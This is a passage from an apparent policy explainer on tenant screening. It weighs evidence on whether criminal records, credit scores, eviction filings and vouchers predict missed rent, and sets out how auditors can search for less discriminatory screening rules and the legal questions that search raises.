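A change in the minimum score gives better evidence. If a landlord raised the minimum from 500 to 550 in June, the outcomes of tenants who moved in earlier with scores between 500 and 550 can show whether the increase was worth making, but not how applicants below 500 would have done. A landlord could also admit a random tenth of the people who fail, but here that would be only 28 tenants, too few to learn much. A screening company could run the same experiment across many landlords, or look for rejected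 applicants who later rented from another of its customers.

Researchers have instead mostly studied landlords with looser rules, especially nonprofits that house people other landlords turn away. These landlords' tenants often receive subsidies or support services, which may prevent the problems that screening rules are supposed to predict.

### Criminal records

*Success in Housing* (Warren 2019), written for the Minnesota research group Wilder Research, is the largest of these studies. Four nonprofit landlords in and around Minneapolis and St. Paul supplied records on 10,509 households that had lived in their buildings between 2010 and 2017. In 28 percent of the households, at least one adult had a criminal conviction before moving in. About 14 percent of all households had what Warren counted as a negative outcome, meaning that they left without notice or for a reason such as a lease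 violation or unpaid rent.

Of households with a conviction, 25 percent had a negative outcome, compared with about 9 percent of the others. But people with convictions also tended to be younger and poorer, and more of them lived alone. Warren used a regression to estimate that similar households without convictions would have had a negative outcome 17 percent of the time. She concluded that household characteristics explain most of the 25 percent rate. However, they explain only about half of the 16-point gap between the groups, and the other 8 points remain linked to the convictions.

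The risk depended on the offense. Households with a major drug conviction were 9 percentage points more likely to have a negative outcome. The difference was 6 points for property offenses, 5 for assault and 4 for fraud, though the drug and assault results were only weakly significant. The other 11 categories, including drunk driving, marijuana possession and minor public order offenses, showed no significant effect. Having children made a larger difference than any conviction. Single parents were 16 points less likely to have a negative outcome than single adults under 65 without children.

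Age of record mattered too. The ranges below, calculated from Warren's standard errors, show how precise each estimate is.

| Most serious question for a lookback rule | Change in risk, in points | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Felony less than 2 years before move-in | +10 | 0 to +19 |
| Felony 2 to 5 years before | +6 | −1 to +13 |
| Felony 5 to 7 years before | +2 | −6 to +10 |
| Felony more than 7 years before | −2 | −8 to +3 |
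| Misdemeanor less than 2 years before | +5 | +1 to +8 |
| Misdemeanor 2 to 5 years before | +1 | −3 to +4 |
| Misdemeanor more than 7 years before | 0 | −2 to +3 |

These figures are good evidence against rejecting people for old misdemeanors, because even the top of the range is a small risk. The evidence on felonies five to seven years old is weaker, because Warren found no significant effect but had too few such households to rule out an added risk as large as 10 points.

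Warren had no data on tenants' earlier housing, employment, mental health or substance abuse, so the estimated effect of criminal records probably includes some of the effects of those factors. But the landlords had already rejected the applicants they considered riskiest, so the tenants with records may have been less risky than other applicants with records, which would make the estimate too low. Warren judged the first bias to be larger and concluded that the study overstates the risk. The study cannot be used to assess the risk from arson or major sex crime convictions, because most of the buildings excluded people who had them.

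Wilder Research's *Criminal backgrounds impact on housing success* is weak evidence on whether criminal records predict missed rent, since only 2 percent of households left for nonpayment. Most negative outcomes were lease violations, which depend partly on how strictly a manager enforces the lease. About half the households lived in buildings with full support services, and the study acknowledges that its results may not apply to the wider rental market.

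Criminal records can help a landlord predict which tenancies will fail even if youth and poverty account for part of the 25 percent failure rate, but the test requires the filter to be necessary. If she already applies an income requirement, only the risk that the income requirement misses should count toward the need for a criminal record filter. And a filter that treats a ten-year-old misdemeanor like a recent felony excludes many people to whom the 25 percent figure does not apply.

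A smaller study avoided much of the selection problem because the housing provider did not exclude people for criminal records. Daniel Malone's *Assessing Criminal History as a Predictor of Future Housing Success* (2009) followed 347 formerly homeless adults with mental illness or addiction who moved into supportive housing in Seattle. Of these tenants, 51 percent had a record and 72 percent succeeded in their housing. Having a record did not predict failure, but tenants with more drug or property crimes did fail more often, which fits Warren's results for those offenses. With about 175 tenants each in the groups with and without records, the study could reliably detect only gaps of at least 13 or 14 percentage points, so it could easily have missed the 8-point difference that Warren found.

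### Credit scores

A general credit score estimates how likely someone is to default on a debt, which according to *Credit Scores* (2024) usually means paying any debt at least 90 days late in the next two years. A tenant who stops paying a credit card but pays the rent on time counts as having defaulted. HUD noted that many households in financial trouble pay the rent first, and that doing so generally doesn't improve their scores.

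The landlord's best reply is that financial trouble tends to last. In the same paper's data, 85 percent of consumers in default were still in default a quarter later, so a bad credit record may well identify people who are currently short of money. A validation study would still be needed to show whether those people miss rent. HUD's warning covered existing scores that nobody had shown to predict tenancy behavior, and it exempted any score designed and proven to do so.

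Screening companies say they have built such scores. TransUnion SmartMove's *Best rent non payment articles for landlords* claims that ResidentScore, which weighs more than 200 variables, predicts eviction risk 15 percent better than a generic score. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well the generic score did. If the fifth of tenants whom the generic score rated lowest included 40 of every 100 who were later evicted, a 15 percent improvement would raise that to 46. The claim is also about evictions, which partly reflect landlords' choices. Any score built from rental outcomes is based only on people whom some landlord accepted.

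According to *Experian RentBureau releases indepth study of rent*, in the trade publication MultifamilyBiz, Experian found that applicants with one prior rental debt defaulted at more than three times the average rate. People who had repeatedly moved out owing money were nearly six times as likely to later move out owing money as people who had always paid on time. Rent history also separated safer from riskier applicants with similar credit scores, which suggests that a general credit score misses much of the relevant information. Experian sells rent payment histories, so it has a commercial interest in that result, but the result is plausible because past rent payments are closer to what the landlord wants to predict than credit scores are.

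A tenant's credit score can change with the payments it counts, even when the tenant's behavior stays the same. A HUD study, *Potential Impacts of Credit Reporting Public Housing Rental Payment Data*, found that adding public housing tenants' rent payments to two scoring models could give more of them a score, and more of them a good one, although some tenants' scores would fall. The study did not test whether the scores predict missed rent, with or without the rent data.

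### Eviction filings

An eviction filing shows only that a landlord started a case. Liao, Ortuzar and colleagues (2025) note in *The “Scarlet E”* that filings in most states stay public even if the judge dismisses the case, the tenant wins or the two sides settle. They cite an estimate that about two-thirds of filings in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, led to an eviction order, and about a quarter led to an eviction by the sheriff.

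A screening rule that counts every eviction filing can look valid because of the cases that landlords won. Suppose 300 applicants have a past filing, 200 with an eviction order and 100 without one. If 60 of the 200 and 10 of the 100 later fall behind on rent, the rate for all 300 is 23 percent, compared with 10 percent for applicants with no filing. The 100 applicants without an order also had a 10 percent rate, so they are no riskier than applicants with no filing, but a landlord could present the combined rate as proof that filings predict missed rent. A validation study therefore has to report results separately by how the case ended.

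HUD wanted landlords to ignore eviction cases that were settled or dropped, as well as those the tenant had won. The argument for ignoring settlements is weaker, because a tenant who agrees to repay three months' rent may have settled a case the landlord would have won. A landlord could reasonably argue that such a settlement is evidence of risk, but would need outcome data to prove it. HUD also pointed out that some eviction orders have nothing to do with the tenant's conduct, as when an owner takes the building off the rental market.

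There is some evidence that actual evictions are informative about tenants. The Becker Friedman Institute summary concludes that because evictions are expensive, landlords mostly evict tenants who have become persistent nonpayers, not those with temporary difficulties. But that conclusion comes from a model of landlords' decisions, and it concerns the tenancy that ended, not how the tenant's next one will go.

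Warren's data provide only a rough test. She graded buildings by how much rental history they required, from those that housed only homeless people to those that demanded a good recent history with no evictions in three years. Households in the strictest buildings were 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a negative outcome than those in the least strict. Warren calls the link significant, but given her standard error, the true difference could be anywhere from about 9 points lower to 1 point higher. Her measure also captures each building's requirements rather than each applicant's record.

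The clearest findings are about how a public eviction filing affects a tenant. Illinois sealed new eviction cases during the pandemic until April 1, 2022, and Liao and colleagues compared tenants whose cases began before and after that date. Only 0.4 percent of the sealed cases appeared in a commercial screening database, and the share rose by 67.6 percentage points once filings became public again. Tenants with a public filing were 5.5 percentage points more likely to move within a year and 3.1 points more likely to be living doubled up with friends or relatives. Liao and colleagues found no increase in homelessness and no clear effect on credit records, though the credit estimates were imprecise.

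If an eviction filing itself makes it harder to find a stable home, some of the tenant's later trouble may come from the screening and not from anything the filing revealed about them, which complicates validation.

### When a voucher pays most of the rent

Even a score that predicts missed rent is less useful to a landlord when a public agency pays most of the rent. Suppose the rent is $1,500 a month and a tenant who stops paying misses three months. Suppose also that 20 percent of low scorers and 10 percent of high scorers stop paying, which is a generous assumption about the score's accuracy. Without a voucher, the landlord loses $4,500 each time, so accepting a low scorer instead of a high scorer costs an extra $450 on average. If the agency pays $1,200 a month and the tenant owes only $300, the landlord loses $900 each time, which a one-month security deposit would cover, and the average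 extra cost falls to $90.

A tenant with a voucher is also less likely to stop paying. HUD explained that the housing agency has already judged the rent affordable for her and will pay more if her income falls. If that halves the difference between low and high scorers, the extra cost falls to $45, a tenth of what it was. Warren also found that each additional $100 of monthly subsidy was associated with a risk of a negative outcome about 1 point lower. Credit problems from before the voucher are even less predictive, because the tenant then had to pay the full rent herself.

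A landlord's strongest objection is the cost of eviction, which the Becker Friedman Institute summary puts at two to three months' rent. A voucher does not reduce that cost.

| Average extra cost of accepting a low scorer | No voucher | Voucher | Voucher, with half the difference in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed rent only | $450 | $90 | $45 |
| Missed rent plus an eviction costing $3,750 | $825 | $465 | $233 |

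If landlords have to evict every tenant who stops paying, the score keeps more than half its value in the second column and more than a quarter in the third. The voucher argument is therefore very strong for lost rent and weaker for eviction costs. To settle this, an auditor would need to know how often landlords evict voucher tenants over their small share of the rent, and whether low scorers account for more of those evictions. The plaintiffs in the SafeRent case alleged a simpler flaw, that the score ignored vouchers. A landlord who worries about property damage would need separate evidence, because a general credit score is not designed to predict it.

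### What happens when governments restrict screening

Landlords have an interest in avoiding bad tenancies, because an eviction that costs two to three months' rent takes 13 to 20 percent of the rent from an average tenancy, and they cannot know in advance who will stop paying. According to *HUD Announces Key Fair Housing Updates*, published by the National Apartment Association, the landlord trade group has asked HUD for clear rules on which convictions can disqualify an applicant and for an end to individual assessments. *Banning Criminal Background Checks Will Lead To More Housing Discrimination, Not Less*, an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that landlords who know less about applicants will make worse matches, evict more people and leave the business.

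One argument against limiting tenant screening is that landlords who can't see applicants' records will judge them by race instead. Economists call judging a person by the supposed average of a group statistical discrimination. Gorzig and Rho (2025) tested the claim in Minneapolis in *The impact of renter protection policies on rental housing discrimination*. From June 2020, the city barred larger landlords from considering most older convictions, evictions more than three years old, and credit scores. It also limited income requirements and security deposits. The researchers emailed landlords under invented names that suggested white, African American or Somali American applicants. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Unintended consequences of limiting rental screening*, they answered more than 6,700 listings in Minneapolis and neighboring St. Paul, which adopted similar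 rules nine months later.

After the law took effect, the gap in positive replies between white applicants and each of the other two groups grew by more than 15 percentage points in Minneapolis. The increase was largest for men's names, homes with two or more bedrooms and areas with more reported crime. Discrimination also rose relative to St. Paul.

The result is worrying, but the timing makes it hard to be sure of the cause. The law took effect a few months into the pandemic and days after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. However, Gorzig and Rho got similar results after leaving out the part of the city with the most property damage, and the pandemic affected both cities. The result for larger homes is harder to explain, because these are more often single-family houses and the law at first covered only landlords with more than 15 units. Some landlords who rent out houses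 have that many units, and others may have thought the law already applied to them.

*Enforcement Risk and Screening in Rental Markets* (Arefeva, Hu and Timmins, 2024) found a similar pattern nationally, using more than 25,000 inquiries sent while states were lifting their pandemic eviction bans at different times. Property managers discriminated more while they could not evict, shifting replies from African American to white applicants without replying to more people overall. The shift changed who eventually moved in. It was illegal, but the researchers calculated that it was profitable for the managers.

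| Study | What changed | What happened | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorzig and Rho | Minneapolis limited the use of records and scores | The racial gap in replies grew by more than 15 points | Who got a lease, and whether people with records gained |
| Arefeva and colleagues | States ended bans on eviction | Discrimination was higher while the bans lasted | Whether losing access to records has the same effect as losing the power to evict |
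| Liao and colleagues | Illinois made new eviction filings public again | Tenants with public filings moved and doubled up more | Whether sealing hurts renters without filings |

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies looked at different people. Liao and colleagues measured what happened to tenants with a filing, while the email studies measured how landlords treated strangers who might have had one. Both effects could occur at once. Liao and colleagues did not look for statistical discrimination, and they thought a temporary policy was unlikely to change how landlords screen.

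Research on hiring is just as divided. Gorzig and Rho describe an experiment by Agan and Starr in which employers contacted young white men 7 percent more often than young Black men before a law stopped employers from asking about criminal history on the first application, and 43 percent more often afterward. A second study also found more discrimination against young Black men, but other researchers showed that its results depended on the statistical model. Two more studies found that such laws helped people with records get public sector jobs. Landlords may behave differently, since they may only need a good enough tenant, while employers may be looking for the best candidate.

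A landlord who ignores emails from people with Black-sounding names commits disparate treatment, whatever records the law lets her see. The risk that landlords will do this is a reason for cities that restrict screening to send their own test emails, because an audit of the software would miss applicants whose first message got no reply. That risk does not make a particular screening rule necessary at step two.

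## How does an auditor find a less discriminatory screening rule?

An auditor looks for a less discriminatory rule by running the same applicants through many candidate rules, discarding those that serve the landlord's interest too poorly, and comparing the disparities of the rest. The search supplies evidence for the third step of the burden-shifting test, where the plaintiff has to prove that a less discriminatory rule would serve that interest. A landlord or screening company can also run the search before anyone sues. The computing costs little, but it is harder to decide how much worse than the current rule an alternative may perform, because neither courts nor regulators have fixed a limit.

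### Why equally accurate rules have different disparities

Two screening models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose models A and B each reject two applicants who would have paid the rent. Model A rejects two Black applicants, while model B rejects one Black and one white applicant. The models are equally accurate, but model A has the larger disparity.

Different models can often predict the same outcome about equally well, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that because of it, a developer whose model has a disparity can almost always find another that predicts as well with a smaller disparity. Some of the variation between models is random, because training software usually makes random choices, such as which records to learn from, so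 a second run produces a slightly different model. According to *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), models that work in quite different ways, such as a linear formula and a large collection of decision trees, can also reach similar accuracy.

Developers' choices can also affect disparities, including the choice of what the model predicts. Black and colleagues cite research on tax audits in which a model had a smaller disparity when it predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether the taxpayer had committed fraud. A screening company could make a similar change by predicting the rent a tenant will owe instead of whether a landlord will file for eviction.

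A very accurate model leaves less room for improvement because it has few errors to redistribute. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) gives a formula for that limit. It rates a rule by the share of good outcomes the rule accepts minus the share of bad outcomes it accepts, and the user can weight the two shares differently. In the earlier validation example, 872 of 1,000 tenants kept up with the rent and 128 fell behind. The minimum score of 500 accepted 74 percent of those who kept up and 56 percent of those who fell behind, so its rating with equal weights is 0.18. By the formula, some rule with equal pass rates across groups could match any rating up to 0.99 in this example.

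A landlord therefore can't defend a disparity just by claiming that fairness always reduces accuracy. But the formula assumes perfect knowledge of how every tenancy will turn out, so a model built from credit and court records may not produce the rule that the formula implies is possible.

### How to run the search

The auditor can state the search as a constrained optimization:

Choose the rule *r* that maximizes R(*r*), subject to D(*r*) ≤ D₀ + t and A(*r*) ≥ A₀

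R is the adverse impact ratio, and D is the share of accepted tenants who default. D₀ is the default rate under the current rule, and t is the increase in that rate the auditor will tolerate. A is the number of applicants accepted, and A₀ is the number the landlord needs to fill her apartments. Without the requirement that A be at least A₀, the auditor could end up choosing a rule that accepts only ten excellent applicants.

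The auditor should set t before looking at disparities, so that nobody can adjust it later to exclude an inconvenient result. She then varies the inputs, their weights and the minimum score, and plots each candidate rule's default rate against its ratio.

Suppose the landlord in the 1,000-applicant example admitted everyone, so the auditor knows how each tenancy turned out. Of the 72 tenants who scored at least 500 and fell two months behind, 36 went on to a serious default, which means owing at least three months' rent.

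| Candidate rule | White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | Adverse impact ratio | Serious defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current score, minimum of 500 | 480 (80%) | 240 (60%) | 0.75 | 36 of 720 (5.0%) |
| Score without credit card balances | 474 (79%) | 252 (63%) | 0.80 | 36 of 726 (5.0%) |
| Score that weighs rental debts more heavily | 468 (78%) | 280 (70%) | 0.90 | 39 of 748 (5.2%) |
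| Current score, minimum of 450 | 546 (91%) | 308 (77%) | 0.85 | 50 of 854 (5.9%) |
| Score based on income and job history | 462 (77%) | 300 (75%) | 0.97 | 47 of 762 (6.2%) |

If the auditor tolerates no increase in defaults, the best alternative is the score without credit card balances, which has a ratio of 0.80. If she tolerates an increase of half a point, the best alternative is the score that weighs rental debts more heavily, which has a ratio of 0.90. Lowering the minimum to 450 is worse than using the rental debt score, which has both a higher ratio and fewer defaults.

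The auditor should also check that an alternative rule does not harm other protected groups. In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the law firm Relman Colfax would not recommend any alternative that created a significant new disparity for another protected group, significantly worsened an existing one, or predicted risk meaningfully less accurately for one group than another.

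### Confirming the result on new data

The rule that scores best in the search will look better than it really is, because searching through many candidates favors rules that did well by chance. The auditor therefore has to measure the chosen rule again on applicants whose data was not used in the search.

Laufer and colleagues tested how much of the improvement holds on new data. They repeatedly sampled up to 100 models at random, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of data, and tested it on another. On data about who earns more than $50,000 a year, the gap shrank by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model and search. Performance improved for random forests, which average many decision trees, but fell for logistic regression, a simpler formula. On a much smaller set of German credit data, where the gap was already tiny, the search did not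 significantly reduce it.

Even a successful search often missed the best model. The chosen model had the smallest gap on the new data in 30 to 73 percent of trials with the income data, and in fewer than 2 percent with the credit data. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts should be wary of punishing a company for rejecting a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. Black and colleagues would let a plaintiff use a rejected model as evidence that the company knew of a better option. The two positions are compatible if the court considers only how the model looked when the company rejected it.

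A plaintiff can abuse the same flexibility. Suppose her rule accepts, by name, every past tenant who paid the rent, and also accepts everyone who applied last year. It would be perfectly accurate on the old records and show no disparity on the new ones, but it would be useless for choosing next year's tenants. Laufer and colleagues point out that complex models can memorize data similarly, with no clear line between memorizing and learning. They therefore define an alternative by its expected performance on future applicants, and a court has to judge whether that expectation is reasonable. A rule of the same type as the landlord's will be easier for a plaintiff to defend than a far more complex one.

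A company may choose between two models that look identical and learn only from data on later applicants that the one it rejected would have had a smaller disparity. Holding the company liable for that choice could be unfair. Laufer and colleagues think a court should ignore the later data when deciding whether the company did wrong, but consider it when deciding what the company should do next.

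Suppose the rental debt score turns away 40 of the 720 applicants who now pass and admits 68 whom the current rule rejects. A real landlord would not know how those 68 would have behaved as tenants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes statistical tests for this situation and requires an alternative to be at least as accurate for each group. This protects against a rule that improves average accuracy by predicting less accurately for Black applicants.

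### When to stop searching

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule for when a company can stop searching for a less discriminatory model. The company first decides how much a reduction in disparity is worth compared with the cost of training another model. After each model, the method calculates the largest improvement the company can expect from the next one, and the search ends when that improvement is no longer worth the cost. The rule answers much of the objection, raised by critics of less discriminatory alternatives, that the search could go on indefinitely because the next model might always be better.

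Suppose a company has trained 100 models and the best leaves an 8-point gap. If all 100 came from the same random process, the company can be 95 percent confident that the next model has at most about a 3 percent chance of leaving a smaller gap. The improvement cannot exceed 8 points, so the expected gain is at most about a quarter of a point. The method's actual limit on the expected gain is somewhat higher because it must hold however often the company checks.

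Hays and colleagues tested the method on public income, employment and mortgage data, but not on tenant screening. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 points among models whose accuracy differed by less than 5 points. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent. Training about four million models cost roughly $165 in computing time. The researchers warn that companies with more data would probably find less variation and pay more per model.

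The stopping rule applies only to the kind of model the company chose to train. If every candidate model uses the same flawed eviction records, training more of them will not show what would happen without those records.

Finding the least discriminatory rule is harder than finding a less discriminatory one. Laufer and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They also showed that a company with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a rule very close to the least discriminatory one. For linear models, they describe a method by Gillis, Meursault and Ustun that searches a fixed dataset while limiting both kinds of error, which in tenant screening would be accepting tenants who default and rejecting tenants who would have paid.

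Black and colleagues argue that companies should have to search for less discriminatory alternatives before they use a model, because they hold the data and already test many versions. Under their proposal, a defendant at step two of a disparate impact case would have to show a reasonable search as part of proving that its model was necessary. Some courts used to place a similar burden on defendants in housing cases, but HUD's 2013 rule gave it to plaintiffs. Black and colleagues acknowledge that HUD would have to amend its regulation, but HUD now proposes to delete it. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes that in lending, the CFPB's 2023 fair lending report called on lenders to search even when nobody had sued them.

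### How much worse may the alternative be?

HUD's regulation requires only that the landlord's interest "could be served" by the alternative. In 2013 the department declined to require that the alternative be "equally effective", because many housing practices are hard to quantify. Courts have been inconsistent. Relman Colfax cites a federal court in New York that followed HUD's wording in 2017 and a 2021 Ninth Circuit housing case that used the stricter phrase "equally effective".

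In the example, the rental debt score raises serious defaults from 5.0 to 5.2 percent, or about one more for every 470 tenancies. If each default costs the landlord three months' rent at $1,500 and an eviction at $3,750, the extra cost averages about $18 per tenancy, a tenth of a percent of a year's rent, or roughly $12,700 across 720 apartments. If some of those apartments would otherwise stand empty, rent from the 28 additional qualified applicants could far exceed that cost.

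The landlord could answer that the newly admitted applicants are riskier than the ones they replace. Suppose that 5 of the 68 newly admitted applicants defaulted (7.4 percent), compared with 2 of the 40 people the new score turned away (5 percent). A difference based on seven defaults could easily be due to chance. The alternative probably serves the landlord's interest under HUD's wording, but it fails a standard of strict equality, in which case the plaintiff would have to rely instead on the score without credit card balances.

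The company chooses the tolerance when it runs its own search, and a court decides whether that choice was reasonable if someone sues. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a paper that covers disparate impact in lending, lists three tolerances that recur in practice:

- The alternative performs within one or two percentage points of the current model.
- It falls within the margin of error of the current model's performance.
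- It outperforms an earlier version of the company's own system.

A tolerance of one or two percentage points is generous when the outcome is rare, since on a 5 percent default rate it would allow 20 to 40 percent more defaults. A landlord can more easily apply a comparison with an earlier system. If she accepted scores as low as 450 last year and was satisfied with a 5.9 percent default rate, she can hardly claim that 5.2 percent would now harm her business. An auditor should therefore ask for past minimum scores, including any the landlord relaxed to fill vacancies.

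### The Upstart monitorship

The online lender Upstart and the monitor of its lending model disagreed about how to find a less discriminatory model. Upstart's model uses unconventional data, including an applicant's education. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that this could harm borrowers of color, and the two groups and Upstart agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

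Relman Colfax found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at less than 90 percent of the rate for white applicants. It then searched for alternatives by changing the model's inputs and training settings. It measured their performance with Upstart's own measure of error, averaged over five tests on data the model had not seen. The average had a standard error of 10 points, so repeating the tests would probably give an average within 10 points of the first. Relman Colfax reasoned that Upstart had accepted that much uncertainty when it adopted its model, so an alternative whose error was no more than 10 points higher should also meet its business needs.

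| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in average error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Change in loans accepted by borrowers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished. The profit figures may overstate the cost because they are based on the assumption that Upstart's model predicts every borrower's risk correctly, but the monitor's analysis suggested that it predicted too many defaults. Model 2 was about as good as Upstart's model at identifying borrowers who would default, so its extra error must have come mainly from predicting who would repay early, which also affects lenders' profits.

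Another test suggested that small differences in error may not last. An alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the period used to build it was only 0.4 points worse on loans from the next quarter. This is weak evidence because the monitor had used later data to decide which inputs to remove.

Upstart objected that the monitor was making the wrong comparison. It preferred to test both models on the same borrowers and measure the difference directly, and it argued that it needed the most accurate predictions possible because it depends on lenders and investors for capital. The monitor's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart refused to adopt the 10-point standard and that the parties ended at an impasse. Upstart adopted most of the monitor's other recommendations, including a search whenever a group's approval ratio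 falls below 0.90, but reserved a newer search technique for ratios below 0.80, citing its cost.

Upstart's method is better at detecting whether a real difference exists, but Relman Colfax was asking whether the difference matters. It warned that companies would "rarely if ever" adopt less discriminatory models if those models had to match the original exactly. That warning is persuasive because developers tune the original model to do well on the measure used in the comparison.

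But the monitor's range narrows as a company runs more tests. With 15 tests instead of five, it would have shrunk to about 5 points, which Model 2 would only just have met. The range also narrows with more data in the rental example. With 720 tenancies, the 95 percent range around a 5.0 percent default rate is 3.4 to 6.6 percent, so the 5.2 percent alternative qualifies easily. With 72,000 tenancies at the same rates, the range is 4.8 to 5.2 percent, and the alternative falls just outside it. A large screening company would therefore face a stricter test than a small landlord for the same change in the default rate. An auditor should also report the difference in dollars, which doesn't depend on sample size.

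### Changes that do not need a new model

A landlord can often reduce a disparity by changing a setting or a policy. Black and colleagues note that the most effective answer may not be an algorithm. The plaintiff needs evidence that the change would reduce the disparity, so the auditor should rerun the screening on the same applicants under each proposed change.

Shorter lookback periods are the easiest to test, because the landlord already enters the number of years for each offense. Warren's Minnesota results support ignoring misdemeanors after two years more strongly than ignoring felonies after five. The auditor should test each offense separately, since ignoring an old conviction doesn't help an applicant who also has a recent one.

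**Ignoring dismissed eviction cases** would help applicants whose landlords never won an order. In the earlier example with three overlapping rules, dropping the eviction rule entirely admitted 12 more white and 32 more Black applicants. If a third of those applicants had filings that did not lead to an order, the share estimated for Cook County, ignoring only those filings would admit 4 more white and 11 more Black applicants and raise the adverse impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.78.

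That small improvement may be enough at step three. Relman Colfax knew of no court or agency that required an alternative to reduce the disparity by a minimum amount. The reduction here is statistically significant (z is about 2.7), but Laufer and colleagues warn that requiring companies to adopt every tiny improvement would expose them to endless challenges.

Counting rent payment history could replace part of the credit score or give applicants another way to qualify. For example, a landlord could accept anyone who scores at least 500 or proves twelve months of on-time rent. Everyone who passes now would still pass, but the disparity could grow if white applicants found it easier to get proof from their landlords. Accepting bank statements as well as landlords' records would reduce that risk.

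**Individual review** means that a person examines each flagged record before anyone sends a rejection, which apparently did not happen for Mikhail Arroyo. His landlord's filter flagged 762 searches in 2018, and reviewing them at an hour each would have taken about 15 hours a week across the whole company. Reviewers may excuse white applicants more often than Black ones, so the landlord should give them written criteria and log the results by race.

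Exempting voucher holders from credit scoring makes sense because a public agency pays most of their rent, but it reduces the racial disparity only if the voucher holders who fail the credit screen are disproportionately Black or Latino. The auditor has to check that in the landlord's own market. The landlord can keep checking voucher holders' rental history, which bears more directly on the risk of eviction or damage. A landlord who worries about the tenant's share of the rent can check whether the applicant paid that share in their last subsidized apartment.

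These changes can overlap as much as the rules themselves do, so the auditor should also test them in combination.

### Is choosing a fairer rule itself discrimination?

Comparing rules by their racial effects means considering race, which critics argue civil rights law forbids. HUD made the constitutional version of this argument in its August 2026 notice, warning that disparate impact liability pushes organizations toward "racial balancing". The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment permits a government to use race only under strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored method. HUD relied on *Students for Fair Admissions*, the 2023 decision that struck down race-conscious college admissions, and its reasoning would apply equally to a landlord searching for a better screening rule.

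Black and colleagues first reply that the Equal Protection Clause does not apply directly to private companies. This answers the objection only in part, because a public housing agency is a government body and HUD objects that the government pushes private organizations to use race. Their stronger reply is that a search for a less discriminatory rule need not classify any individual by race. The college admissions case concerned the use of an applicant's race in deciding whether to admit that applicant. An auditor who compares two screening rules uses race only to measure group results, and the software then applies the chosen rule to everyone without data on anyone's race.

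An auditor can check whether a rule uses race by changing the race listed for each applicant and rerunning the rule. If any decision changes, the rule uses race, which is disparate treatment. A lower minimum score for Black applicants would fail this check. Passing does not rule out disparate treatment, because a rule can rely on a close proxy for race. Black and colleagues acknowledge that some techniques, such as training a model to produce equal selection rates, may raise legal concerns.

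A court could find Upstart's treatment of colleges harder to accept than a choice between two formulas that both ignore race. Upstart grouped schools by their graduates' average income, but adjusted the figures so that schools where at least 80 percent of students belonged to one racial group had the same average as other schools. An applicant's result therefore depended on the racial makeup of her school, though not on her own race.

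The motive for choosing a neutral rule could still create legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had discriminated when it threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few minority candidates had scored well enough. A rejected white applicant might make a similar claim about a landlord who changed her rule to admit more Black tenants. But identifiable people had already earned those results, and the Court said that employers may consider how to make a test fair before they give it. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court also approved of race-neutral ways to reduce segregation in housing. A future court could take a narrower view, particularly if it adopts HUD's reasoning.

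A landlord or vendor faces the least legal risk if it searches for a less discriminatory rule before putting one into use, sets the minimum acceptable performance first, and keeps race out of the model's inputs. It should also avoid setting a target ratio, because a landlord who keeps changing the rule until the groups pass at equal rates is doing what HUD describes. The law does not require equal rates.

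## What happens when the records behind a screening report are wrong?

An applicant can lose an apartment because of an error in a screening report. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the FCRA alongside the CFPB, has settled at least four cases over careless screening procedures since 2018, most recently in July 2026. A fair housing audit is unlikely to catch these errors, because a company can wrongly flag one group three times as often as another while the two groups' pass rates stay almost equal. An auditor therefore has to check the records as well as the outcomes.

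### How errors get into a report

Errors can arise in the court file, in a data broker's copy of it, in the software that matches records to applicants, or in the layout of the finished report.

A court file may show that a landlord sued but not how the case ended. If the screening company copies the file, the report lists an eviction filing with no outcome, which a landlord can easily mistake for an eviction. In *Limiting Public Access to Eviction Records* (2025), the Network for Public Health Law calls records that do not reflect an eviction "false positives."

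Brokers' copies of court records go out of date. According to Shelterforce's *Tenant Screening Companies Profit from Eviction Records, Driving Housing Insecurity* (2022), brokers often collect eviction cases from online court databases right after a landlord files. If a court later seals the case, the copy may stay in the broker's database and still reach landlords. Sealing works much better when it happens at filing, as it did in the Illinois cases that Liao and colleagues studied. Old records cause a similar problem. The FCRA bars companies from reporting most eviction cases and unproven criminal charges after seven years, but a company that doesn't purge its files will report them anyway.

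Duplicates often result from how a report lays out its records. A county database and a state database may both hold the same conviction, and one eviction case can produce both a filing and a judgment. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), filed against the screening company RentGrow, describes a report that numbered six records for an applicant who had two. According to the complaint, vendors had often sent RentGrow records with clear headings and with the events of each case grouped together, but RentGrow replaced that formatting with its own. An automated rule that allows one eviction case but not two would reject an applicant whose only case appears twice.

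The remaining type of error, the false match, attaches a stranger's record to the applicant.

### One matching rule, step by step

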